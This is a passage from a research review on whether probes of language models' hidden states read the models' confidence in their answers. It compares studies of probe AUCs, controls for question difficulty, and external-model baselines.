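In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced these accuracies almost exactly but criticised the dataset. Many of the false sentences are absurd, such as one about zebras flying, and the model may never have come across some of the true ones. They also repeated the original test on 245 sentences that OPT had written. The classifier's AUC was 0.77, but its accuracy was only 64%, rising to 73% when they raised the cut-off for "true" to about 0.89. At that cut-off, a sentence with a score of 0.8 counts as false, so the raw score is a poor guide to how strongly the model believes the sentence.

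In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions at any length, marked the answers, and compared linear probes at different tokens. These included the "exact answer token", such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUCs for two of the models on trivia questions, maths questions and WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. The last row uses the output probability of the least probable token in the exact answer.

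| Signal | Mistral 7B: trivia / WinoBias / maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia / WinoBias / maths |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.72 |
| Probe at exact answer token | 0.85 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Probe at last token of the response | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Output probability | 0.75 / 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.61 / 0.89 |

A probe's AUC is already well above chance at the end of the question, falls as the model starts to write, and peaks at the answer itself. For Mistral on trivia, a probe at the last token of the response did worse than one applied before the model had written anything. A low AUC may therefore mean only that the researchers probed the wrong token.

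The peak at the answer would fit a second-order evaluation, in which the model checks an answer once it has one. A simpler explanation would also fit, because the hidden state at that token carries information about which answer the model gave, and a probe can learn that some answers are right more often than others.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise patterns of error. The probes detected questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. We would expect this difference if the hidden states carry a credence, because a model can be as confident in a consistent mistake as in a correct answer, but any measure of how much the model's answers vary would also produce it.

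### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working and often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split this working at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the intermediate answer in each piece was correct, and trained a probe to predict this from the hidden state at the end of the piece. They tested six models on three sets of maths problems and one of logic puzzles.

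Zhang and colleagues summarise the results as AUCs above 0.7 and calibration errors below 0.1. The calibration error is the average gap between the probe's scores and the share of answers that are right. However, their detailed figures include an AUC of 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the logic puzzles, and calibration errors of 0.13 or 0.14 in three of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

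Their best-known result is an AUC above 0.9 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. It comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, though the largest they tested had 70 billion. The test used 104 pieces of reasoning from only 25 problems, and pieces from the same problem aren't independent, so the exact figure is uncertain.

They also tested whether a probe works before a piece reaches its answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of the piece. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through and 10% lower at the midpoint. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the pieces in the training data ended in right answers, so always guessing "right" would do about as well as the probe at its peak. The AUC of 0.84 at the end of the piece is better evidence that the probe separates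 right answers from wrong ones.

A hidden state partway through a later piece can also carry information about answers the model wrote in earlier pieces. If the model is about to repeat one of those answers, the probe may be scoring an old answer rather than predicting whether a new one will be correct. These results therefore fall somewhere between Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' forecasts from the question alone and Orgad and colleagues' judgements of finished answers.

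### What transfer between datasets adds

If a probe works on questions unlike those it trained on, it can't be relying only on peculiarities of its training set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found signs of such peculiarities. The directions they learned from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, and several worked poorly on other datasets. The direction learned from trivia questions transferred best, probably because trivia covers so many subjects that no narrow cue works for all of them.

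But transfer is often partial. When Kadavath and colleagues trained only on trivia, their largest model had an AUC of 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on GSM8K and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on every task except GSM8K raised the GSM8K AUC to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues found that probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but a probe trained on GSM8K reached only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

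Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but they had replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus that value, so 0.3 became 0.7. When they subtracted the AUC they could get from output probabilities alone, little of the apparent transfer remained. What remained was mostly between tasks that draw on similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

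A general signal of difficulty or fame would explain successful transfer just as well as a credence would. A probe can also rank answers well on new problems but be poorly calibrated there. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to AIME problems with an AUC of 0.81, but its calibration error on them was 0.31. This miscalibration doesn't count against the credence reading. If a credence of 0.9 goes with 85% right answers on puzzles but only 50% on competition problems, a probe that learned from the puzzles will still output 0.85 for that credence on the competition problems.

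### Whose information it is and whether the model uses it

These studies show that hidden states contain information about correctness, and that a linear probe can often extract it. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best probe in 24 cases and chose a linear one in 15, though their method favoured small probes among the ten best. Later layers of the model could easily use information that a linear probe can extract, but these results don't show whether they do.

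It is also unclear whether the probe has found anything beyond what the model's output already reveals. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a correctness direction in each of 12 models. On three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the direction did worse than the model's own choice among lettered options in all 36 comparisons, but better than the probability the model gave to the answer's words in 34 of them. A probe can therefore seem to uncover hidden knowledge when researchers compare it with a weak measure of the model's output. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that on these tests the direction reads out the model's decision about which answer to give.

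They found an exception in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where the direction beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41 points. This direction was also nearly at right angles to the directions from the knowledge tests, so two probes trained on the same kind of label may be measuring different things.

Orgad and colleagues found a similar gap between hidden states and output when they used a probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. On some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They infer that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. But the probe had learned from labelled examples which features of the hidden state go with right answers, and the model itself may never combine those features into a preference for the right answer.

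Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the model they tested has information about whether its answers are correct but fails to make full use of it. They stopped the model's reasoning as soon as the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed 0.9. This cut token use by 19% and left accuracy unchanged at 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%.

If the model doesn't use this information, the probe isn't reading a credence. But the model may use it for something other than deciding when to stop. It may also have learned in training to keep checking answers it is already confident in, as a student might check a sum she is sure of because her teacher expects it. In this experiment, the researchers acted on the probe's score, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself ever uses the information.

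## Controls for question difficulty and other cues in the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a classifier given only the text of a trivia question can predict a model's accuracy about as well as a probe. A probe with a high AUC may therefore have learned little more than which questions the model tends to get wrong.

### Three cues and a way to subtract them

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three cues of this kind. One is an incomplete answer key. In ParaRel, a set of questions built from templates, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Other correct answers are marked wrong, so a probe can learn to predict "wrong" for any question about someone's field of work.

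The subject of the question is another cue. If a model answers science questions more accurately than history questions, a probe can give every history question a low score, regardless of whether the model can answer it. The type of question is also a cue, because a model can get about half of all yes/no questions right by guessing. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B got 73% of yes/no questions right but only 40% of those asking for a number.

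Seo and colleagues estimate what the model's own information adds by subtraction:

A(model's information) ≈ A(hidden states) − A(question only)

Here A is a measure of prediction such as the AUC. To get the last term, they used Sentence-BERT, a language model with only 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector, and trained a classifier to predict from that vector whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They assume that Sentence-BERT can detect a question's subject and type but stores too few facts for the gaps in its knowledge to match those in Llama's.

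They also repeated the test with weaker cues. They tested on subjects absent from the training data for ParaRel and Explain (a set of requests to explain a named person or thing). They removed questions that offer two options from HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. They removed yes/no and numerical questions from Mintaka and tested on new subjects. The table gives AUCs, with differences calculated before rounding.

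| Test set | Probe | Question only | Difference | Probe, weaker cues | Question only, weaker cues | Difference, weaker cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Explain | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

Seo and colleagues report original differences of 0.09 for Mintaka and 0.12 for HotpotQA, but their scores for the full test sets differ by 0.10 on both.

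The probe's AUC on ParaRel fell from 0.89 to 0.70 on new subjects, so much of the original score probably came from recognising the subject. Seo and colleagues also tested a measure based on output probabilities. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. This measure's AUC on ParaRel did not fall on new subjects (0.73, against 0.69 on familiar ones). It scored higher than the probe there and on Mintaka with weaker cues (0.76 against 0.73), but lower on new subjects in Explain (0.62 against 0.69).

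### What the subtraction assumes

The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of information contribute separately, so that their scores add up to the score of the hidden states. This can't be true of AUCs, because two useless sources would each have an AUC of 0.5, and these would add up to a perfect 1. The difference makes sense only as a gain over the question-only score.

The size of that gain depends on how much information the two sources share. Suppose the model in the earlier example of easy and hard questions really has credences of 0.9 and 0.3 in its answers. A classifier that sees only the question already has an AUC of 0.81, and adding the model's credences doesn't raise it. The gain is therefore zero, even though the model has credences and the probe reads them. Compared with guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, the same credences would give a gain of 0.31.

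Seo and colleagues present their measure as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. A full Shapley value would average the two gains, 0 and 0.31. They compute only the first, because the second would require giving a classifier the model's own information with everything about the question removed, which nobody can do.

The difference can also overstate Llama's self-knowledge. Llama represents questions better than Sentence-BERT does, so its hidden states may carry information about difficulty that the smaller model's embeddings lack, and the subtraction would not remove it. A probe on another large model's hidden states would be a stricter baseline.

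On ParaRel, the difference doubled when the subjects changed, though the model stayed the same. Seo and colleagues think the probe draws more on the model's own information when the cues are weak. That may be right, but a baseline of 0.58 also leaves more room for improvement than one of 0.83.

### Comparing two answers to the same question

In a stronger control, researchers sample several answers to the same question and check how often the probe scores a right answer above a wrong one. The question's subject, type and difficulty are the same for both answers, so a probe that relies only on the question scores them equally and gets an AUC of 0.5.

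Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how the usual AUC, which pools answers to all questions, combines two comparisons:

pooled AUC = λ × within-question AUC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUC

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets five of the ten answers right on every question. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 right–wrong pairs, but only 100 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 of them, or 1%, are from the same question. A probe that ranked answers perfectly within each question and at random between questions would have a pooled AUC of about 0.505. With one answer per question, λ is zero, so the pooled AUC does not measure how well the probe ranks answers to the same question.

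Difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUC. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems, basing each score on whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. The score used neither the problem's text nor the solution, yet its AUC was 0.873. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty had a pooled AUC of 0.945, but its AUC within tasks was necessarily 0.5 because it gave every run of a task the same score. Predictors that used the agent's actions reached 0.73 to 0.75 pooled but only 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks.

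Bulut also rebuilt an experiment from David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025). After only four tokens of reasoning, David's probe had predicted with an AUC of 0.84 whether a model would solve a maths problem. Bulut's version, on a different model, reached 0.849. On 22 problems with 256 solutions each, the same probe had a within-problem AUC of 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is about chance. A new probe trained on differences within problems reached only 0.556 after 32 tokens. The weak signal at the start came mostly from three problems on which failures were rare.

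The within-question comparison can't test a probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers, because such a probe always scores 0.5, even if it perfectly reads the model's forecast of its own success.

A probe that reads credence could have an average AUC of 0.5 even after the model has answered. Suppose a model gives only two answers to each question, one right and one wrong, and is always more confident in the one it gives more often. Suppose also that the more frequent answer is right on half the questions. A probe that read this confidence perfectly would have an AUC of 1 on those questions and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.5. Wrong answers that the model is more confident in therefore lower the AUC, but they aren't evidence that the probe fails to read credence.

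### A test on a looped model

Kirin used both controls on a looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model had to classify a statement as true, false or unknown from a few facts and rules. In his first result, the probe beat surface features by 0.76 to 0.52, but the baseline included no measure of difficulty.

Kirin therefore generated answers to 1,164 new questions from the two hardest levels and fixed the analysis in advance. The new baseline combined the token probabilities with six facts about the question, including the length of the required proof, the number of rules and which option was correct. As before, the probe read the first 48 tokens of answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

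| Comparison, second set of questions | Baseline | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across questions | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |
| Two answers to the same question | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Across questions, adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the AUC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong, and whether the interval included zero depended on small changes in how the software split the questions for cross-validation. Kirin calls the result unresolved. He also says it doesn't measure what share of the hidden states' information is about difficulty, since the information in the hidden states and the baseline can overlap.

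The hidden states did clearly better than the baseline at comparing answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%. Difficulty, subject, prompt length and other features that both answers share can't explain this result.

The comparison doesn't remove differences between the answers themselves. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where the wrong one concluded sooner, but in only 52% of the others. The probe may have detected that the model was about to reach a conclusion early, which can happen with or without doubt. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the same 48 tokens also picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, so the information was in the visible text too.

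The result has not yet generalised. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on grade-school maths problems and in 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the model, and both intervals include chance.

### Difficulty before and during the model's work

David's probe became less accurate over the whole sample as reasoning went on, which he attributes to a change in the sample. Solutions to easy problems finish early, so only 566 of the 1,500 solutions were left after 512 tokens, and most of those were to hard problems. He reports that the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within the easy problems and within the hard ones, so the overall decline may not mean that the model becomes less sure of its progress.

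Bulut kept the set of solutions fixed for the first 128 tokens, and the pooled AUC still fell from 0.849 to about 0.55 by the 32nd token, so a changing sample can't fully explain the decline. He thinks the early hidden states contain information from the prompt, including how hard the problem is, and that this information fades as the model writes.

Diffusion language models make it easier to separate the prompt's contribution from the answer's, because they start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps. Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, probed two such models and found AUCs of 0.61 to 0.80 before the models had filled in any of the answer. A probe at the end of the prompt in Qwen-2.5-7B, a conventional model, did about as well on most tasks.

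Chiu and Liu then tested whether the early signal was specific to each attempt. For each request to produce structured data, they started five attempts with different random seeds, scored them after one step and finished only the highest-scoring one. This didn't improve the success rate, so they conclude that the early signal reflects the difficulty of the prompt. On reasoning and coding tasks, the AUC rose by a further 0.08 to 0.11 as the models worked.

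Probes can find information in finished answers that isn't about question difficulty. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared programs that six diffusion models had written for the same problem. Within problems, their probes reached AUCs of about 0.68 to 0.82. They also made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and a probe separated working versions from broken ones with an AUC of 0.67. But in one model where they compared the probe with output probabilities, the probe scored 0.842, only slightly more than the 0.838 for a measure of how concentrated those probabilities were.

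Output probabilities also tend to carry more information about the question than about the particular answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of computing certainty from these probabilities in five models. In all 20 combinations, certainty ranked questions by the model's success rate better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. A signal that varies mostly with the question may therefore still come from the model's own uncertainty about what to write.

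### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

"Difficulty" can mean how hard a problem is for people or how often a particular model fails on it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used competition problems with both measures, the first based on students' results. They trained separate probes to predict each measure from the model's hidden states before it answered. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. When they let one model reason for longer, it solved more problems, and the correlation with its success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

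The distinction affects how we should interpret a correctness probe. A model could base its confidence on how hard students find a question, and so have low confidence in answers it usually gets right. A probe trained on correctness would learn to adjust for this, so its estimates would be more accurate than the model's own confidence.

*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) describes its method as estimating difficulty "as perceived" by the model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on hidden states and used its output at the end of the question. They called a question easy if the model got it right in all three attempts and hard otherwise. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, the network separated easy from hard questions with an AUC of 0.94 for one model. When they asked that model itself to judge the difficulty, the AUC was 0.52.

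The label records the model's success, so it doesn't show that the model itself treats a question as hard. The weak result from asking the model is also what we would expect if only the added network turns the information into an estimate of difficulty.

### Difficulty as a ground for confidence

Seo and colleagues regard predicting failure from the question as reading comprehension rather than self-awareness. They imagine someone who knows little history but a lot about Abraham Lincoln. She can tell that she knows about Lincoln, but a probe that had learned to give history questions low scores would predict that she doesn't.

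The example shows that such a probe can miss a credence, but someone whose confidence follows difficulty can still have one. A student who doubts her answer because the problem looked hard really does doubt it, even if anyone could have predicted that from the question, and her doubt may lead her to check her work.

The control shows only which information is enough to produce the probe's score. The model could still have a credence even if the probe uses question difficulty.

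The three cues are not equally good grounds for confidence. Someone guessing between two options should expect to be right about half the time, and a poor record in a subject is a reason to doubt one's answers in it. But an incomplete answer key is no reason to doubt that Bernoulli worked in mathematics, only a reason to expect that this answer may be marked wrong. A probe that gives a lower score because the key is incomplete has learned to predict how answers are marked.

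A credence in a particular answer also can't be based on difficulty alone. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and a probe outputs 0.7 after it answers "Canberra" in one run and 0.7 after it answers "Sydney" in another. The two scores are compatible as forecasts that the model will do well on this question, but they would be incoherent as credences held at the same time, because they add up to 1.4 and at most one of the answers can be right. The model might become more confident in whichever answer it has just written, as people sometimes do when they treat their own choice as evidence. Without such an effect, a probe whose score never changes with the answer can read at most the model's confidence that it can handle the question.

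The Lincoln case suggests a way to separate a model's credence from the apparent difficulty of the question. Researchers could take subjects in which a model does badly and select the questions it keeps answering the same way, even after rewording or a challenge. A probe that reads the model's credence should score those answers high, whether or not they are correct, while a probe that reads only apparent difficulty would score them as low as the model's other answers in that subject.

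## Predicting one model's accuracy from another model's hidden states

A second large language model is a stricter baseline than the small embedding model that Seo and colleagues used. Researchers give it the same questions as the target model, record its hidden states, and train an external probe on them to predict whether the target answers correctly. If the external probe does as well as the self-probe, the self-probe may be using only facts about the question that any model could pick up.

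### Public and private information

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, describe a hidden state as having two parts:

h ≈ z(public) ⊕ z(private)

The symbol ⊕ joins the two parts. The public part holds features of the question, such as its subject and the names in it. The private part holds whatever is specific to the model, such as whether it has retrieved the relevant fact. Ashuach and colleagues don't locate these parts in the vector. They infer that private information exists from what they call the premium gap:

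premium gap = AUC of the self-probe − AUC of the best external probe

A positive gap could also arise because one model represents public features better than the others do. In that case, its hidden states should also be unusually good at predicting the other models' accuracy. Researchers can check this by training probes on each model's hidden states to predict every model's accuracy.

### Language models as predictors of each other

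Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared whole language models instead of probes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions each of them gets right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. The predictor saw either the question alone or the question with the target model's response. The table gives AUCs.

| Target | Predictor | Question and response | Question only |
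|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.784 | 0.732 |

When Qwen could see the response, it predicted Llama's accuracy much better than Llama did, and better than it predicted its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama to its greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right against Llama's 78.3%. Qwen can often detect Llama's mistakes because it can answer those questions correctly, but it can't detect its own mistakes this way.

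This version therefore mostly tests which model has more knowledge of the subject. A junior doctor may be sure of a wrong diagnosis. A specialist who reads it will be better at predicting whether it is right, but the junior doctor still has a degree of confidence in it.

Removing the response takes away most of Qwen's advantage. Xiao and colleagues point out that the two models then predict Llama's results almost equally well, with an accuracy of 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama. The AUCs are more informative, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right and always predicting "right" would be as accurate as either model. Qwen's AUC is higher on both targets, by 0.031 on itself and 0.006 on Llama. Averaged over the two targets, self-prediction is about 0.01 ahead of cross-prediction, and two pairs of smaller models show differences of 0.009 and 0.005 in the same direction. These differences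 are too small to establish that the models have private information, but they don't rule out a little.

Fine-tuning might hide a model's self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without fine-tuning them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of each model's accuracy, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84. Gemma3-4B was worse at predicting its own accuracy (0.59) than that of any of the other four (0.63 to 0.74).

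They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, including its own. It predicted its own accuracy with an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when they trained it on its own record alone. The combined records contained far more examples, but other models' records can help only if the models tend to succeed and fail on similar questions.

Two other studies found that one model can detect errors in another's text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes detectors for invented names, dates and citations, built on five models. Their AUCs on other models' text were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model results, and detectors built on larger models did better. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) found that classifiers using the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model could locate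 the start of false passages in Mistral 7B's text about as well as classifiers using Mistral's own. But their test contained only 57 such starts, and which model did better depended on the type of classifier. In both studies the external model reads the finished text, so it may be checking the claims against its own stored information.

### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before any response. They probed every fifth layer and averaged the AUCs over layers. The target models, whose accuracy the probes predicted, were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each target, the external probes were trained on hidden states from the other two models or from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model of similar size that does not answer questions. Three of the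 five datasets, Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, test recall of facts. The other two are MATH and GSM1K, a set of school word problems.

Across all questions, only Gemma's self-probe beat the best external probe, by about 0.02 on each factual dataset. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external predictor of the other two models' accuracy, so its self-probe could have done better just because Gemma represents questions better.

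Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was masking private information. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An external probe can therefore detect whether the model it reads will succeed and use that as a prediction for the target.

Suppose that models A and B answer 1,000 questions, and that each model's hidden states contain a perfect signal of its own success and no other information about correctness. An external probe for A has only B's signal to go on:

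| Result | Questions | B's signal | Prediction for A | Prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | success | right | yes |
| Both wrong | 300 | failure | wrong | yes |
| Only A right | 100 | failure | wrong | no |
| Only B right | 100 | success | right | no |

The external probe is right on 800 of the 1,000 questions and has an AUC of 0.79, although it has no access to A's private signal. On the 200 questions where the models disagree, it is wrong every time and its AUC is 0.

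Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all kinds of question but tested them only on those where the target and the external model disagreed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because an external probe could then succeed by reversing its own model's signal. In the example, a probe trained on only the last two rows would learn that A is right whenever B is wrong. Its AUC would rise from 0 to 1 without any information from A.

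The next table gives the premium gaps.

| Target | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | all | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-2-9B | disagreement | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | disagreement | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 | 0.012 |
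| Qwen-2.5-7B | all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | disagreement | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

On the disagreement questions, the self-probe has a statistically significant lead in all nine factual settings. In mathematics, it leads in only one of six settings, and that lead isn't significant. The contrast is similar when small neural networks replace the linear probes.

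Ashuach and colleagues describe the self-probe's lead on factual questions as about 5%, but the AUCs differ by only 0.015 to 0.034. The percentage is the difference divided by the gap between the external probe's AUC and a perfect AUC of 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap, which implies an AUC of about 0.50 for the external probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. The same calculation gives the self-probes AUCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 across the nine factual settings, so these probes barely separate right answers from wrong ones on these questions.

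They expected low AUCs here because models tend to disagree on questions where they are uncertain. If a model's credence is close to 0.5 for most of these questions, even a probe that reads it perfectly will do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The low AUCs therefore don't count against the view that probes read credence, but they mean that the case for private information rests on a very weak signal.

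### Whether the lead shows private information

The disagreement set also puts external probes at a disadvantage. In the worked example, suppose that A's hidden states contained no information about A's success. A self-probe would give every question the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5. It would still beat the external probe's AUC of 0, because B's signal predicts the wrong outcome for A on every question in the set. A's self-probe can therefore outperform the external probe because of private information in B.

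Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that the disagreement questions are harder. They reply that harder questions should lower all the probes' performance about equally, whereas the external probes' performance fell more. But the external probes' performance would also fall more if the signals from their own models were misleading.

The embedding model is a fairer comparison because it answers no questions and so should have much less of a success signal of its own to distort the probe's predictions. The self-probes beat it too on the factual datasets. However, it may represent question difficulty less well than the other models do, which would exaggerate the self-probes' lead. The factual results still make it likely that hidden states contain some model-specific information about correctness, but how much is uncertain.

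Ashuach and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and a source for external probes. On the disagreement questions, its self-probe led by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA but had no lead on Mintaka. When its hidden states were included among the external baselines, the leads of Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B on Mintaka stayed the same size but were no longer statistically significant. On GSM1K, the best external probe now beat the smaller models' self-probes by 0.09 to 0.17. These GSM1K figures are imprecise because the dataset has only 1,000 questions and the models disagree on a small share of them.

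### A trace of memory retrieval

On factual questions, the lead is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and grows towards the last layers. On MATH the difference stays near zero throughout, and on GSM1K the external probes do better in most layers. Ashuach and colleagues think the factual lead reflects memory retrieval, because a model processing a question gathers what it has stored about the people and things mentioned, and models differ in what they have stored.

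A trace of how well retrieval went can predict a model's accuracy without being a credence. If a library catalogue search returns a single record, that record is more likely to be the right book than one picked from forty results, but the catalogue has no confidence in either case. A model's hidden states might similarly show whether retrieval went well without the model treating this as a reason for confidence or doubt.

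Much of what the self-probes detect seems to be familiarity with the particular things a question mentions. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the target's hidden states for this shortened text. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On GSM1K they were no better than chance, presumably because you can't tell how hard a math problem is from nouns like "savings account".

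The self-probe's lead in the late layers could also come from the answer itself. The model computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the last token of the question, so a self-probe may be detecting answers that are often right, while an external probe can only predict the target's answer from another model's hidden state. Comparing the self-probes with the target's output probabilities would help to show how much of the lead comes from this, but Ashuach and colleagues don't make that comparison.

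In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a similar objection to studies in which models describe their own activations better than other models can. A model already computes in its own representational space, which another model must first learn to interpret. They conclude that the advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

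A trace of retrieval could still be the basis of a credence. People often judge how sure they are by how easily an answer comes to mind, and a model might do the same. But Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They suggest moving hidden states along the correctness direction to see whether the model's answers become more or less accurate, which would test whether the direction affects retrieval. Researchers would need to check whether the same change makes the model more cautious, even when its answer stays the same, to test whether the direction carries a credence.

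### Whether a credence has to be private

An external probe's success is weak evidence that a model lacks credences, because people can often predict what others believe. Two students who took the same course are likely to be sure of the same theorems and unsure of the same ones, so each could use her own confidence to predict the other's. Models trained on much the same text may also have credences similar enough for an external probe to do well, even if each model acts on its own credences.

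This could explain the results in mathematics. If a model is less confident about problems that need more steps, any model that can estimate the number of steps can predict that confidence. The timing of the probe may matter too. Ashuach and colleagues limited factual answers to 32 tokens but allowed up to 2,048 for mathematics, and the probe reads the hidden state before the model generates any of them. A self-probe might gain an advantage if it read the hidden state later, after the model had done some of the work.

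Researchers usually compare a model with an outside observer to test whether the model can introspect, which is a stronger claim than that it has credences. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that don't follow from one's training data, and tests whether models can predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond. Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass the test in *Looking Inward* by computing the response it would give and reading off the relevant property. The model would then be using information that outsiders lack, but it wouldn't need to represent any of its own states. Predicting a response is also different from judging how likely it is to be right.

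Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in their strong sense requires a model to have both privileged access and states that represent its other states. In their view, a state that merely varies with another "is not thereby *about* it". A model can have a credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia without meeting either condition. Similarly, a dog can expect its dinner even if it doesn't represent that expectation and its owner can predict it by looking at the clock.

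The case is less clear for a model's confidence that its own answer is right, since this is a belief about itself. But Singh and colleagues also describe the philosophical view that people learn about their own minds through the same inferences they use to understand others. On that view, a model could judge its own reliability from public evidence, such as the question's subject, and an outside observer could reach the same estimate.

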